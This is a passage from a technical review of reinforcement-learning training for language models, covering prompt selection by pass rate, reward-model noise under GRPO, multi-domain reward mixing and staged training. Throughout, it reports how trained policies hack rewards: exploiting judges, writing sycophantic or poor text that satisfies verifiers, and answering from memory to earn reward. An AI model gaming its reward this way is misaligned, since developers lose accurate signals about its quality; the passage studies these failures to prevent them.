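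OpenAI published no curve of quality during training, so this case doesn't show that an earlier checkpoint would have been better. The rewards may have been badly weighted from the start, in which case stopping sooner would have produced a milder version of the same behaviour. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to treating behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good.

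## Choosing prompts by difficulty and by how well they can be scored

The prompts used in training affect how soon the policy's performance starts to decline. ByteDance's policy declined earliest on creative writing and similar tasks, where the reward was based only on preference. Before training starts, developers can leave out prompts from which the policy would learn nothing or on which it would be rewarded for the wrong things.

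Most methods select prompts by difficulty, which researchers measure in two ways. A prompt counts as difficult if it has a low pass rate, meaning that a verifier accepts few of the policy's answers, or if a reward model gives those answers low scores. The pass rate measures how often the policy succeeds, provided that the verifier works. A reward model's score depends on both the policy's ability and the reward model's errors, which an over-optimised policy exploits.

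### Pass rates and the training signal

GRPO learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and writes $G$ independent responses, the verifier gives all of them the same reward with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

Every advantage is then zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

| Pass rate | All rewards equal, 8 samples | All rewards equal, 16 samples |
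|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.75 (or 0.25) | 10% | 1% |
| 0.9 (or 0.1) | 43% | 19% |
| 0.95 (or 0.05) | 66% | 44% |
| 0.99 (or 0.01) | 92% | 85% |

In a batch of 128 prompts, each with a pass rate of 0.95 and eight samples, only about 43 prompts produce any gradient. The other 85 take sampling time without changing the policy. Removing such prompts makes training faster and its updates less noisy, but does not fix a flawed reward.

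Selecting prompts by difficulty can bring only a small measured benefit. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) reports a controlled comparison on a mixture of mathematics, code and instruction-following prompts. Training on all the prompts gave an average benchmark score of 59.89, removing those with pass rates of 0 or 1 gave 60.24, and training on the easier half alone gave 59.44. Differences this small could easily change with another random seed.

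*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports a larger effect on training speed. When one, two, six or seven of eight responses to a prompt were correct, the training program sampled new continuations from the opening of an earlier response. It chose the length of the opening so that about half the continuations would succeed. In a mathematics run with a 4-billion-parameter model, training converged at step 110 with this method and at step 211 without it.

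Pass rates change as the policy learns, so a filter based on them needs updating. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026) surveys methods that reuse rewards from earlier steps, sample a few trial responses at each step, or estimate a prompt's difficulty from similar prompts. Past rewards alone can be a misleading guide to current difficulty. The method in *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) picks prompts by their history and then checks them again, and most of those that failed the second check were too easy.

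### Filters for verifiable tasks

Wang and colleagues started with 49,000 problems for the mathematics stage of Nemotron-Cascade. They had an older 7-billion-parameter model attempt each problem 16 times and removed those it solved at least 75 percent of the time. This left 14,000 problems, though the paper also says 18,000. The threshold would be too strict for a policy no better than the older model, because a prompt with a pass rate of 0.75 still produces a gradient 90 percent of the time. But the policies in training were probably stronger, so their pass rates on the removed problems would be closer to 1.

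After each epoch, or pass through the problems, the team filtered again and removed problems that the policy had solved on every attempt or on none. Hard problems had a 10 percent chance of returning, because the policy might have since learned to solve them, and easy ones had a 1 percent chance, because the policy might have forgotten how. With this scheme, about 90 percent of the training samples contributed to learning.

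Other filters removed problems that the verifier couldn't score reliably. The team dropped multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, where guessing often works, and proofs, which a program that matches final answers can't check. It also had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each problem up to eight times and kept only those where the majority answer was correct. For competitive programming, it removed problems whose tests missed edge cases. It then removed programming problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved in all eight attempts or that DeepSeek-R1-0528 failed in all eight, which left 9,800 programming problems.

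Checks like these become more important once a developer has removed the easy problems, because filtering by difficulty can concentrate faulty problems in the training set. A problem with a wrong recorded answer looks hard because the policy's correct solutions are marked wrong. If 500 of the original 49,000 problems had such errors and all 500 survived the difficulty filter, their share would rise from 1 percent to 3.6 percent.

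*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of verifier error in TMax, a collection of command-line tasks. Some verifiers accepted work that exploited a leaked answer or skipped part of the task. Others rejected correct solutions because the reference answer was wrong or the tests allowed only one implementation. A policy trained on 3,500 randomly chosen TMax tasks had a clearly lower average score across four benchmarks than the paper's main model.

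*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 106-billion-parameter model at Amazon on public data, with a similar pair of filters. The team kept a reasoning problem only if a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, earned the reward on it at least once, which gave some evidence that the problem had a solution and that the verifier would accept it. They then dropped problems that the policy never solved or solved more than 80 percent of the time. During training, they sampled four times as many prompts as they needed and kept only those with an average reward above 0 and at most 0.8. As the policy improved, prompts it had never solved before could enter the batch without anyone changing the threshold.

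A few samples give only a rough estimate of a problem's difficulty. Chang and colleagues removed coding problems that the policy solved in all four trial attempts, but a problem with a true pass rate of 0.8 has a 41 percent chance of being removed under this rule. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.1 has a 43 percent chance of going unsolved in eight attempts, so a developer who permanently discards unsolved problems will lose many that the policy could learn from. The Rufus-Air team kept its unsolved coding problems for this reason.

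### Why learned rewards behave differently

A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so a prompt that the policy has mastered still produces a gradient. For example, four good answers might score 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83. Their mean is 0.815 and their standard deviation is 0.011, so GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would produce the same advantages. If the four answers are equally good, the policy trains on noise in the scores, with advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

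*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses this by writing each score as true quality $f$ plus noise with variance $\tau^2$. After the division by the standard deviation, every prompt has the same total weight in the update. The share of that weight due to noise is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2}.$$

If the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.01, it accounts for 0.25 percent of the variance in scores on a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 0.2. It accounts for 80 percent on a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.005. As a policy improves and its answers become more alike, noise makes up a larger share of the variance on more of its prompts.

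The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a Bradley–Terry reward model with and without the division. Removing the division raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7 to 52.6 percent and the ArenaHard creative writing score from 61.1 to 68.1. Removing it made little difference on mathematics with a binary reward, as expected from the analysis when a verifier adds no noise.

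Chang and colleagues found the same problem in a stage that trained the policy to search the web. A language model judged the final answers. It could give partial credit, and it sometimes gave the same answer different scores. When one of 16 responses scores above the rest and the others tie, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of 3.75, whether it leads by a full point for solving the task or by 0.1 for partial credit. In two runs that differed only in this division, the run without it did better at every matched evaluation. Its accuracy on held-out questions ranged from 55.8 to 64.8 percent, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 percent for the run with it.

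The effect can be much worse when an agent almost always fails. If every attempt at a task fails, a tiny bonus for something else accounts for all the variation in reward, and the division enlarges that variation until it dominates the update. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that in such settings the division alone determined whether runs were catastrophic or harmless. All five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) subtract the group's mean and omit the division.

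Leaving it out reduces the influence of prompts whose scores lie close together but doesn't correct a consistent bias. If a judge always scores the longer of two equal answers 0.01 higher, the policy will still learn to write longer answers, only more slowly.

Selecting prompts by pass rate doesn't work as well with learned rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends counting a response as a pass if its reward-model score exceeds a threshold, then keeping prompts with a pass rate of 20 to 80 percent. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, a threshold can't mean the same thing for every prompt, because the preference data determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. A prompt may have a low pass rate because the policy answers it badly or because the reward model's arbitrary offset for that prompt is low. The handbook also recommends dropping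 easy prompts because they provide no contrast, but this reason doesn't hold if training uses the scores themselves, which still differ when every response passes.

The averages in *Rufus-Air* show how large such offsets might be. One reward model gave an average score of −4.2 to the preferred responses in the HH-RLHF dataset and 12.1 to the rejected responses in the Arena Human Preference dataset. The Arena responses were much longer and may well have been better, but Chang and colleagues warn that the scores have no common zero and should not be used to rank the datasets.

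### ByteDance's Pre-PPO filter

The generative reward model at ByteDance compares each response with a reference answer to the same prompt, so a score of 0.5 means parity on any prompt. This gives its scores a common reference point that Bradley–Terry scores lack. Shen and colleagues used it to choose among the five million new prompts that had failed to improve their first run. Their method, Pre-PPO, works as follows:

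1. Score the policy's response to each new prompt against the reference.
2. Normalise the scores within each domain, because some kinds of task receive higher scores than others.
3. Keep the 10 percent of new prompts with the lowest scores, about 500,000.
4. Combine them with the original million prompts and run reinforcement learning again.

About 90 percent of the new prompts had scored above 0.5. If the judge were right, the policy would be beating the reference on almost all of them, which is hard to believe. On tasks without a known answer, the reference was the best of several responses from the starting model, and the team found that reinforcement learning did only about as well as picking the best of five. A reliable judge should therefore prefer the policy about half the time.

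Many of the high-scoring responses turned out to be hacks and worse than the reference when the researchers read them. Hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores. The researchers concluded that low-scoring prompts are harder for the policy and less open to exploitation.

The paper does not make clear which version of the policy wrote these responses. If the starting model wrote them, the judge was overrating text that had not been optimised against it. If a policy already trained on the prompts wrote them, it had learned the hacks, and a low score might mean only that its current hacks did not work on that prompt. More training could then produce hacks that do.

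Some of the lowest scores must also be errors. If the judge's errors vary as much from prompt to prompt as true quality does, and both follow normal distributions, half of the average shortfall in the bottom 10 percent comes from the judge scoring too low. The method can still work, because a judge that underrates all the responses to a prompt by the same amount can still rank them correctly, and training depends mainly on the ranking. The filter removes the prompts where the judge errs most in the policy's favour, which are the ones a policy can exploit.

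### The evidence for Pre-PPO

The researchers tested the filter separately from their other main change, an early emphasis on code and mathematics. For the first 2,000 steps with the 25-billion-parameter policy, Pre-PPO did about as well as training on the original million prompts. It then kept improving until step 4,000, while the baseline levelled off. This fits the claim that the selected prompts delay over-optimisation, but the paper doesn't plot proxy reward beside these test scores, so the baseline may have levelled off because it had nothing left to learn.

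With the 150-billion-parameter policy, the overall score on the harder test set rose by 1.1 points, from 34.0 to 35.1. Scores rose from 28.0 to 30.8 in science and mathematics, and from 35.0 to 37.9 on tasks unlike the training data. They fell by 0.4 points in instruction following and 0.7 in understanding of context. Some of the differences printed in the paper do not match the scores beside them, but the overall gain does. Adding the early emphasis on code and mathematics raised the overall score to 35.4.

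To save computation, the team trained the large policy on prompts it had selected with the small one. If a low score measured only how difficult a prompt was for the policy, prompts selected with a 25-billion-parameter model should suit one six times as large rather poorly. The selection still worked, which suggests that the filter also reflects properties of the prompts and the judge. But the team did not repeat the selection with the large policy, which might have worked better.

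Overall performance declined noticeably when the share of new prompts kept rose from 10 percent to 20 or 50 percent. Shen and colleagues infer that good training prompts are scarce. The decline also fits the reward-hacking explanation, because a looser cut-off admits prompts with higher scores and therefore more exploits.

The paper reports no control run with a random 10 percent of the new prompts. Without that comparison, part of the gain could come from adding a modest number of prompts of any kind, and part of the decline could come from diluting the original million. The first run does show that adding all five million new prompts did not help.

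### What the edit distances explain

To see what the filter had removed, the researchers sampled five responses to each prompt and measured the largest edit distance between any two of them. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. They took a large distance as a sign of coarse differences between responses and a small one as a sign of fine differences, then grouped the prompts by distance.

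The filter mostly removed prompts with large distances on creative writing and role play, where the judge had no known answer, and prompts with small distances on mathematics and logic. When the distance was small, rewards from verifiers separated different responses most clearly. The judge's rewards separated them fairly well if it had a known answer, but were nearly the same if it did not.

From this, the team argues that the policy learns coarse patterns from a judge that has no known answer to compare against, and that learning these too early makes fine distinctions harder to learn later. Responses to creative prompts also stayed more varied than in the baseline under the full method, which included the early emphasis on code and mathematics. Performance improved slightly when the researchers put the excluded mathematics and logic prompts back, so they attribute the damage to the creative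 prompts.

The explanation does not quite fit the filter, because Pre-PPO removes the mathematics prompts that have the fine distinctions the policy is supposed to learn. A simpler reading is that five similar answers to a mathematics problem often mean that the policy solves it every time. Removing such problems would then be an ordinary filter for high pass rates, which would save computation but have nothing to do with the granularity of the responses.

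Edit distance is also a crude measure. Changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, and two good paraphrases can differ in almost every word. Long responses tend to be further apart than short ones, so the creative prompts with large distances may just be those with long answers. A judge that overrates length would produce the same pattern. Shen and colleagues call the measure a rough proxy and have not tested a schedule that orders prompts by it.

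### Prompts that the reward model cannot judge

Pre-PPO favours prompts on which reward is hard to earn. The last stage of *Rufus-Air* gives a reason not to apply that rule to every reward model. In that stage, Chang and colleagues aimed to improve open-ended answers using Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model. They considered prompts from three public preference datasets, including HelpSteer3, which has varied and complex instructions.

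With HelpSteer3 prompts, reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team's explanation is that the reward model could not reliably score the responses that the policy produced during training. From the reward alone, the prompts might have seemed challenging and hard to exploit. The problem did not show up in the reward model's scores for the existing response pairs either. In HelpSteer3, preferred responses averaged 9.6 and rejected ones 3.0, a wider gap than in the other two datasets.

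HH-RLHF, whose responses average under 80 tokens, also caused problems at first, mainly in coding and instruction following. The team removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses, which cut the set from 112,000 to 76,000, and trained the final model on the remaining prompts with a length penalty. On the second version of ArenaHard, the creative writing score rose from 38.6 to 53.0 and the hard prompts score from 83.1 to 89.1. The other benchmarks the team tracked during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. The team gives no scores for the unsuccessful runs, so the size of the initial problems is unknown.

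Other teams have used HelpSteer3 prompts with more success. Wang and colleagues took their RLHF prompts from the 82,000 pairs used to train their 72-billion-parameter reward model, 36,000 of which came from HelpSteer3. Scores improved on most benchmarks, although the RLHF prompts contained no mathematics or code. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a later model trained on HelpSteer3 and chatbot-arena prompts with a large generative reward model, and reports no loss in other domains.

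These projects differ in much more than their reward models, so the comparison is only suggestive. It is consistent with the idea that how hard a prompt is to score depends on the reward model. The reward model's familiarity with the prompts may matter as well as its size, since the 72-billion-parameter model was trained on the same prompts later used to train its policy.

Familiar prompts did not protect every skill. After RLHF, the IFEval score of one of the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade models fell from 66.3 to 45.5. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as length limits. Wang and colleagues explain that some RLHF prompts resembled those in the benchmark, and that the reward model favoured responses with qualities people like even when those responses broke the instructions. Chang's team likewise found instruction-following prompts unsuitable for its reward model.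 In the later Nemotron model, RLHF with a generative reward model had a negligible effect on instruction-following scores.

### Hard examples in preference data

Research on DPO also casts doubt on the idea that harder training data is better. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured the difficulty of preference pairs instead of prompts. They split the data in half, trained a model on one half with DPO and recorded its loss on each pair in the other half. They did this for three splits and averaged the losses. A loss above 0.69 means the model ranks the pair opposite to its label.

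Training on the easier half of the pairs worked much better than training on all of them. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1 to 27.1 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 18.2 to 24.9 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the gain came from leaving out the hard pairs and not from the order.

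To test whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, Gao, Li and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40 percent. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. They conclude that label errors are not the main cause and that the pairs exceed the model's capacity. In support, they estimate that the best share of the data to use rises from 64 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model.

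Reversing the labels rules out only the case where most of the hard labels are wrong, so many of the hard pairs could still be badly labelled. If 30 percent of the hard labels were wrong, reversing all of them would make 70 percent wrong. If the two responses in a pair were about equally good and the label was little better than random, reversing it would make little difference. A second test, which used a reward model to find and correct wrong labels, brought only small gains, but it depends on that reward model being right.

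The result may not carry over to reinforcement learning. DPO has to fit the label on every pair, whereas a policy trained with PPO or GRPO writes its own responses. If those responses to a prompt always fail the verifier, the prompt produces no update. The researchers say they validated their principle only for DPO. Their method also tends to favour longer responses, perhaps because some of the pairs it discards as difficult are ones in which the shorter response was better.

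### Telling a hard prompt from a badly scored one

A low pass rate shows that a prompt is hard only if the verifier accepts correct answers. The easiest way to check is to let a stronger model try the prompt. If it passes even occasionally, and someone reads the accepted answers and finds that they are correct, the prompt is probably hard but fair. If it never passes, the verifier may be faulty, or the problem may be too hard for both models. With few attempts, though, the stronger model may fail on a sound prompt by chance. *Rufus-Air* dropped instruction-following prompts when the stronger model failed four times in a row. If the model has a 0.3 probability of solving a sound prompt on each attempt, this rule would drop the prompt 24 percent of the time.

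This test does not work for a learned reward, because the same judge would score the stronger model's answers. A low score is better evidence of difficulty when the judge compares each response with a good reference, gives similar scores when it repeats the comparison, and agrees with a stronger judge or a human reader about which responses are better. If the judge's ranking changes from one grading to the next, it scores that prompt badly, whatever the average score. A developer can check the judge on a few hundred prompts from each domain before a run, and again on the policy's later responses, since the Rufus-Air reward model had trouble only with later responses.

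High scores also need checking, because ByteDance found its hacks among them. For their web-search stage, Chang and colleagues had the policy attempt each question eight times with its search tools switched off, and removed every question it answered correctly at least once, which was about a quarter of the set. The judge may have scored all of these questions correctly, but rewarding them would have taught the policy to answer from memory instead of searching.

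## Mixing several domains and rewards in one run

Training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward scores highly, even on well-chosen prompts. Mixed training adds rewards that push in other directions. Each batch contains prompts from several domains, and each domain has its own scorer, such as a verifier for mathematics and a judge for chat. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes models trained this way on reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks, partly to keep the optimiser from overfitting to any single domain's reward.

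### How one reward could restrain another

If domain $d$ has weight $\alpha_d$ and reward $R_d$, mixed training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_d \alpha_d\, \mathbb{E}[R_d(x,y)], \qquad \sum_d \alpha_d = 1,$$

which is how *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) states the problem. The domains share one set of weights, so an update for one of them affects the others. *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training generative reward models, separates these effects. If $g_d$ is the gradient of domain $d$'s loss and $\eta$ the step size, one mixed step changes the loss in domain $e$ by approximately

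$$-\eta\Bigl(\alpha_e \|g_e\|^2 + \sum_{d \neq e} \alpha_d\, g_e \cdot g_d\Bigr).$$

The term $\alpha_e \|g_e\|^2$ is the domain's own progress, scaled by its share of the mix. If four equally weighted domains have gradients at right angles, the cross terms are zero and each domain improves a quarter as fast per step as it would alone. A negative cross term means another domain's update undoes some of that progress. If the four gradients have equal length and every pair has an inner product of $-\|g_e\|^2/3$, they cancel completely and no domain improves.

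Suppose that a policy learns to meet word limits by writing clipped, lifeless text. If the habit spreads to chat prompts, the chat judge gives it low scores, and the resulting updates make it rarer on all prompts. But if the policy writes this way only when a prompt sets a word limit, the chat judge never scores that text, so its scores cannot discourage the habit. Updates from one domain can also undo real progress in another as easily as they remove exploits.

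Mixing could also just slow over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, the distance $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If a mixed run moves a quarter as far per step in the directions that affect one reward, the corresponding gold reward peaks at the same height after four times as many steps. A developer could get the same policy by stopping a single-domain run early. To tell the two explanations apart, one has to compare mixed and single-domain runs at the same training reward. True quality should be the same in both if mixing only slows training, but higher in the mixed run if another reward is restraining the exploit.

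### Olmo 3's single-domain and mixed runs

The most direct evidence comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, who released their models' weights, data and code. Their reinforcement-learning set for reasoning models has 104,869 prompts: 30,186 each for mathematics and instruction following, 23,110 for code and 21,387 for general chat. Programs score the responses in the first three domains. For instruction following, a response earns 1 if it meets every constraint in the prompt and 0 otherwise. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores the chat responses between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing them with a reference answer. The training uses no KL penalty.

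The researchers started from an intermediate 7-billion-parameter model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. In separate runs, they trained it on the whole mix, on instruction following alone, on mathematics alone and on general chat alone. The mixed run had a lower training reward than the single-domain run in each of the three domains, but its downstream benchmark results were similar or better.

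The clearest contrast was in instruction following. When the policy trained only on instruction-following prompts, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. The mixed run reached a similar IFEval score and kept its AlpacaEval score high. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that mixing may reduce over-optimisation and prevent some reward hacking.

Slower training alone can't explain that contrast. IFEval uses the same kind of constraint check as the training reward, so comparing the runs at a similar IFEval score is close to comparing them at the same proxy reward. If one run were merely slower, it would lose as much on AlpacaEval as the other run by the time it reached that score.

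But practice on similar prompts is a simpler explanation than restraint on an exploit. A fifth of the mixed run's prompts were chat prompts judged by a language model, and AlpacaEval also uses a language model to judge answers to general questions. AlpacaEval is therefore a less independent measure of quality for the mixed run than for the other run, which had no such practice. It also provides little evidence about the answers to prompts with constraints, where any hacking of the verifier would take place. The policy trained only on instructions may have written poor text to satisfy the verifier, or it may have lost some of its chat ability through lack of practice. Having a strong judge compare both policies' answers to the constraint prompts would help to distinguish these possibilities.

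### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Olmo 3's figures appear to compare the runs at equal training steps. Instruction following makes up 29 percent of the mix. With 64 prompts per batch, as in the final 7-billion-parameter run, a mixed run trains on about 18,000 instruction-following prompts in 1,000 steps, while a run on instructions alone trains on 64,000. The mixed run should earn a lower training reward in that domain just because it trains on fewer such prompts, so the lower reward is weak evidence of less hacking.

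Ettinger and colleagues interpret a similar gap differently in another experiment, where they applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. The mixed run again earned less reward in each domain than the single-domain runs, but here they call each domain "under-optimized" and present the mix as a harder test for training algorithms. Whether a lower training reward is good or bad depends on whether the missing reward would have come from better answers.

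When a mixed run uses as much data per domain as a single-domain run, it takes more steps in total, but each domain gets the same amount of practice. *Maco-RL* (2026) makes this comparison for three kinds of agent task: software engineering, terminal use and Claw. After the same number of Claw tasks, reward on Claw had risen faster in the mixed run than in a run on Claw alone, so the other tasks evidently helped. But faster growth in training reward doesn't rule out hacking, and a policy that learns a domain faster may also find its exploits sooner. *Maco-RL* also reports that reward collapsed when updates alternated between tasks but stayed stable when each update combined gradients from all of them.

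Using equal amounts of data from each domain does not give the rewards equal influence. Olmo 3's version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. If half of the responses to a mathematics problem are correct, their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If the judge scores half of the responses to a chat prompt 0.8 and half 0.7, the advantages are only +0.05 and −0.05, so each chat response has a tenth of the weight in the policy update. Dividing by the standard deviation would equalise the weights, but it would also amplify noise in the judge's scores.

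The most informative comparison for over-optimisation is between the true quality of the mixed run's final policy and that of the single-domain checkpoint with the same training reward. The IFEval comparison approximates this for one domain. Ettinger and colleagues do not report the equivalent for mathematics or chat, where the single-domain runs may simply have gone past their best checkpoints.

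### Longer training on the same mix

This table shows how chat quality changed in the released Olmo 3 models as mixed training went on for longer. All the reinforcement learning used a mix of domains, but the Instruct model had a different selection of prompts from the Think models. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

| Model | Point in training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
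| Think, 7B | Before reinforcement learning | 75.9 | 50.6 |
| | After 1,400 steps | 88.2 | 52.1 |
| Think, 32B | Before reinforcement learning | 80.6 | 78.6 |
| | After 750 steps | 89.0 | 74.2 |
| | After 2,300 steps | 93.8 | 69.1 |
| Instruct, 32B | Before reinforcement learning | 87.3 | 69.7 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 88.8 | 59.8 |

The larger Think model lost 9.5 points on AlpacaEval during reinforcement learning while it gained 13.2 on IFEval. AlpacaEval scores typically vary by about 1.2 points between repeated tests of the same model, so the drop is more than noise. The model had scored 69.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 78.6 after DPO, so reinforcement learning erased the entire gain from DPO. Over the same 2,300 steps, its score on AIME 2025 rose from 70.7 to 78.1. Mixing therefore did not prevent the trade-off between instruction following and chat at this size. It may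 have slowed the decline, but there is no run on instructions alone to compare against.

The size of the judge may explain why the 7-billion-parameter model didn't decline. All the chat rewards came from Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off, which scored 67.9 on AlpacaEval in the same paper's tests. The smaller policy started at 50.6 and the larger one at 78.6, so the larger policy was already a better chat model than its judge. Adding a chat reward can protect chat quality only while the judge can still recognise better answers.

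### Two rewards on the same prompt

In Olmo 3's mix, the constraint prompts have only a verifier, so the policy has to learn good writing from the chat prompts. Wang and colleagues instead combined both kinds of reward on each prompt when they trained the Nemotron-Cascade reasoning models to follow instructions in a stage after RLHF. In their early experiments, using the verifier alone had lowered scores for alignment with human preferences. With only the verifier, a badly written answer to "write a summary within 300 words" earned full reward if it was short enough.

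For a group of responses to one prompt, let $R_i$ be the reward model's score for response $i$. The combined reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\hat{R}_i) & \text{if the response meets every constraint} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \hat{R}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)},$$

where the logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the reward model's contribution between 0 and 1. GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages as usual. Suppose that the policy writes four summaries with a limit of 300 words, and the reward model scores them 4, −2, 6 and 0:

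| Summary | $R_i$ | $\hat{R}_i$ | Combined reward | Advantage | Advantage with the verifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, within the limit | 4 | 0.63 | 1.65 | +1.27 | +1 |
| Poor, within the limit | −2 | −1.26 | 1.22 | +0.68 | +1 |
| Excellent, too long | 6 | 1.26 | 0 | −0.98 | −1 |
| Fair, too long | 0 | −0.63 | 0 | −0.98 | −1 |

A response that breaks a constraint can never score higher than one that meets it, however high its reward model score. Adding the two scores would not ensure this, because the excellent but overlong summary would get 6 points and the good one only 5. The policy would then learn to ignore the limit.

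The poor summary still has a positive advantage because half of the group failed the constraint, so training reinforces it, though less than the good one. Once the policy has learned to meet the constraint, this changes. If all four summaries met it and kept their reward-model scores, their advantages would be +0.68, −1.24, +1.24 and −0.68, and training would make the poor summary less likely. With the verifier alone, all four advantages would be zero, and the policy would get no signal to write better summaries.

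The formula does not prevent exploits that satisfy both scorers. If the reward model overrates lists or a confident tone, the policy can meet the limit and still add them. The risk grows as more responses meet the constraints, because their rewards then differ only by the reward model's scores. Like GRPO, the formula divides by the standard deviation, so it magnifies negligible differences between equally good summaries. Once the responses meet the constraints, the stage amounts to RLHF on instruction-following prompts, where this reward model had already favoured pleasing answers that broke the instructions. The verifier still blocks that error, but only for the constraints it checks.

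With the combined reward, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's IFEval score rose from 45.5 to 83.3, and its ArenaHard score fell from 89.9 to 86.3. For the 14-billion-parameter model, IFEval rose from 56.2 to 81.3 and ArenaHard fell from 93.1 to 90.2. Another 8-billion-parameter model, which could answer with or without reasoning, lost 2.1 points on ArenaHard after training on instructions with reasoning off and without the combined reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that a policy is less likely to write poor text to satisfy the verifier when reasoning is off. They don't give scores for a matching run with the verifier alone, so it is unclear how much damage the combined reward prevented.

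### Interference between domains

Mixing can also hurt performance, because updates for one domain can undo real progress in another. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and chat, and on each domain separately. The mixed run's validation scores stayed clearly lower than those of the single-domain runs in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and slightly lower in code. If every run had the same number of steps, the mixed run trained less on each domain, which explains part of the gap.

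*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that changing the proportions of the mix doesn't remove the problem. It also found mixed training worse than the best single-domain models. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), a model trained on 13,333 examples from each domain was 2.7 points more accurate overall than models trained on one domain. This doesn't necessarily contradict the first paper, because the overall score also tests each single-domain model outside its own domain. A mixed model can therefore have the highest overall score even if each single-domain model is more accurate in the domain it was trained on.

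Lin and colleagues found that checking whether two domains' gradients point in opposite directions at the same checkpoint is an unreliable way to detect interference. In 32 trials, they made one update on mathematics and then one on chat, and measured how much the chat update lowered the probability of the starting model's answers to other mathematics prompts. Conflict between the gradients had a correlation of −0.19 with this drop. A better predictor was how much the chat update raised the probability of tokens that the mathematics update had just made less likely, with a correlation of 0.40 (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.69). The size of the drop doesn't depend on whether the answers were correct, so it may reflect harmless changes in wording as well as lost ability.

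Their remedy, called OSOL after the paper's title, tries to stop consecutive updates from reversing each other:

1. At each step, choose one domain as the focus. The batch still includes the others, but with less weight.
2. Score the focus domain's sampled tokens with both the current policy and the previous checkpoint, to find those that the last update made less likely.
3. Lower the advantages of these tokens slightly, and most for those whose probability fell furthest.
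4. Update the policy with GRPO as usual.

The main experiments used 7,500 training examples per domain. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, the benchmark scores in percent were:

| Method | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.1 | 33.1 | 21.0 | 63.9 | 42.8 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 26.0 | 20.7 | 69.0 | 43.0 |
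| GRPO with a KL penalty | 55.4 | 25.4 | 19.0 | 72.7 | 43.1 |
| OSOL | 58.2 | 45.3 | 19.3 | 70.0 | 48.2 |

Under plain GRPO, code got worse even though a quarter of the training examples were code. More than nine tenths of OSOL's gain in the average comes from code, and instruction following remained below its starting level. The correction in step 3 is also sensitive to how the domains are weighted. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, keeping the correction but weighting all domains equally reduced the average from 22.4 percent before training to 18.2 percent.

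None of this shows whether OSOL affects over-optimisation, because the paper does not compare training reward with true quality. If interference had been holding back an exploit, removing it would let the exploit grow along with real skills. On the 8-billion-parameter model, an ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 raised GRPO's average from 35.1 to 37.0 percent, compared with 37.4 percent for OSOL, and did better than OSOL in code, instruction following and chat.

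## Ordering the training in stages

A training run that mixes rewards applies all of them from the first step to the last. Developers can instead introduce rewards in stages, so that they train on an unreliable reward for a short time and a reliable one for longer. They disagree about the order. DeepSeek and ByteDance trained on verifiable tasks first and added learned preference rewards later. Nvidia trained its Nemotron-Cascade models with RLHF first and then on verifiable tasks.

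### What changes from one stage to the next

A new stage continues training the previous stage's policy with different prompts, rewards or settings. If the developer also replaces the reference model, a KL penalty no longer measures how far the policy moved in earlier stages. Developers also commonly change the limit on response length. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy and response length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the limit for R1-Zero to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200.

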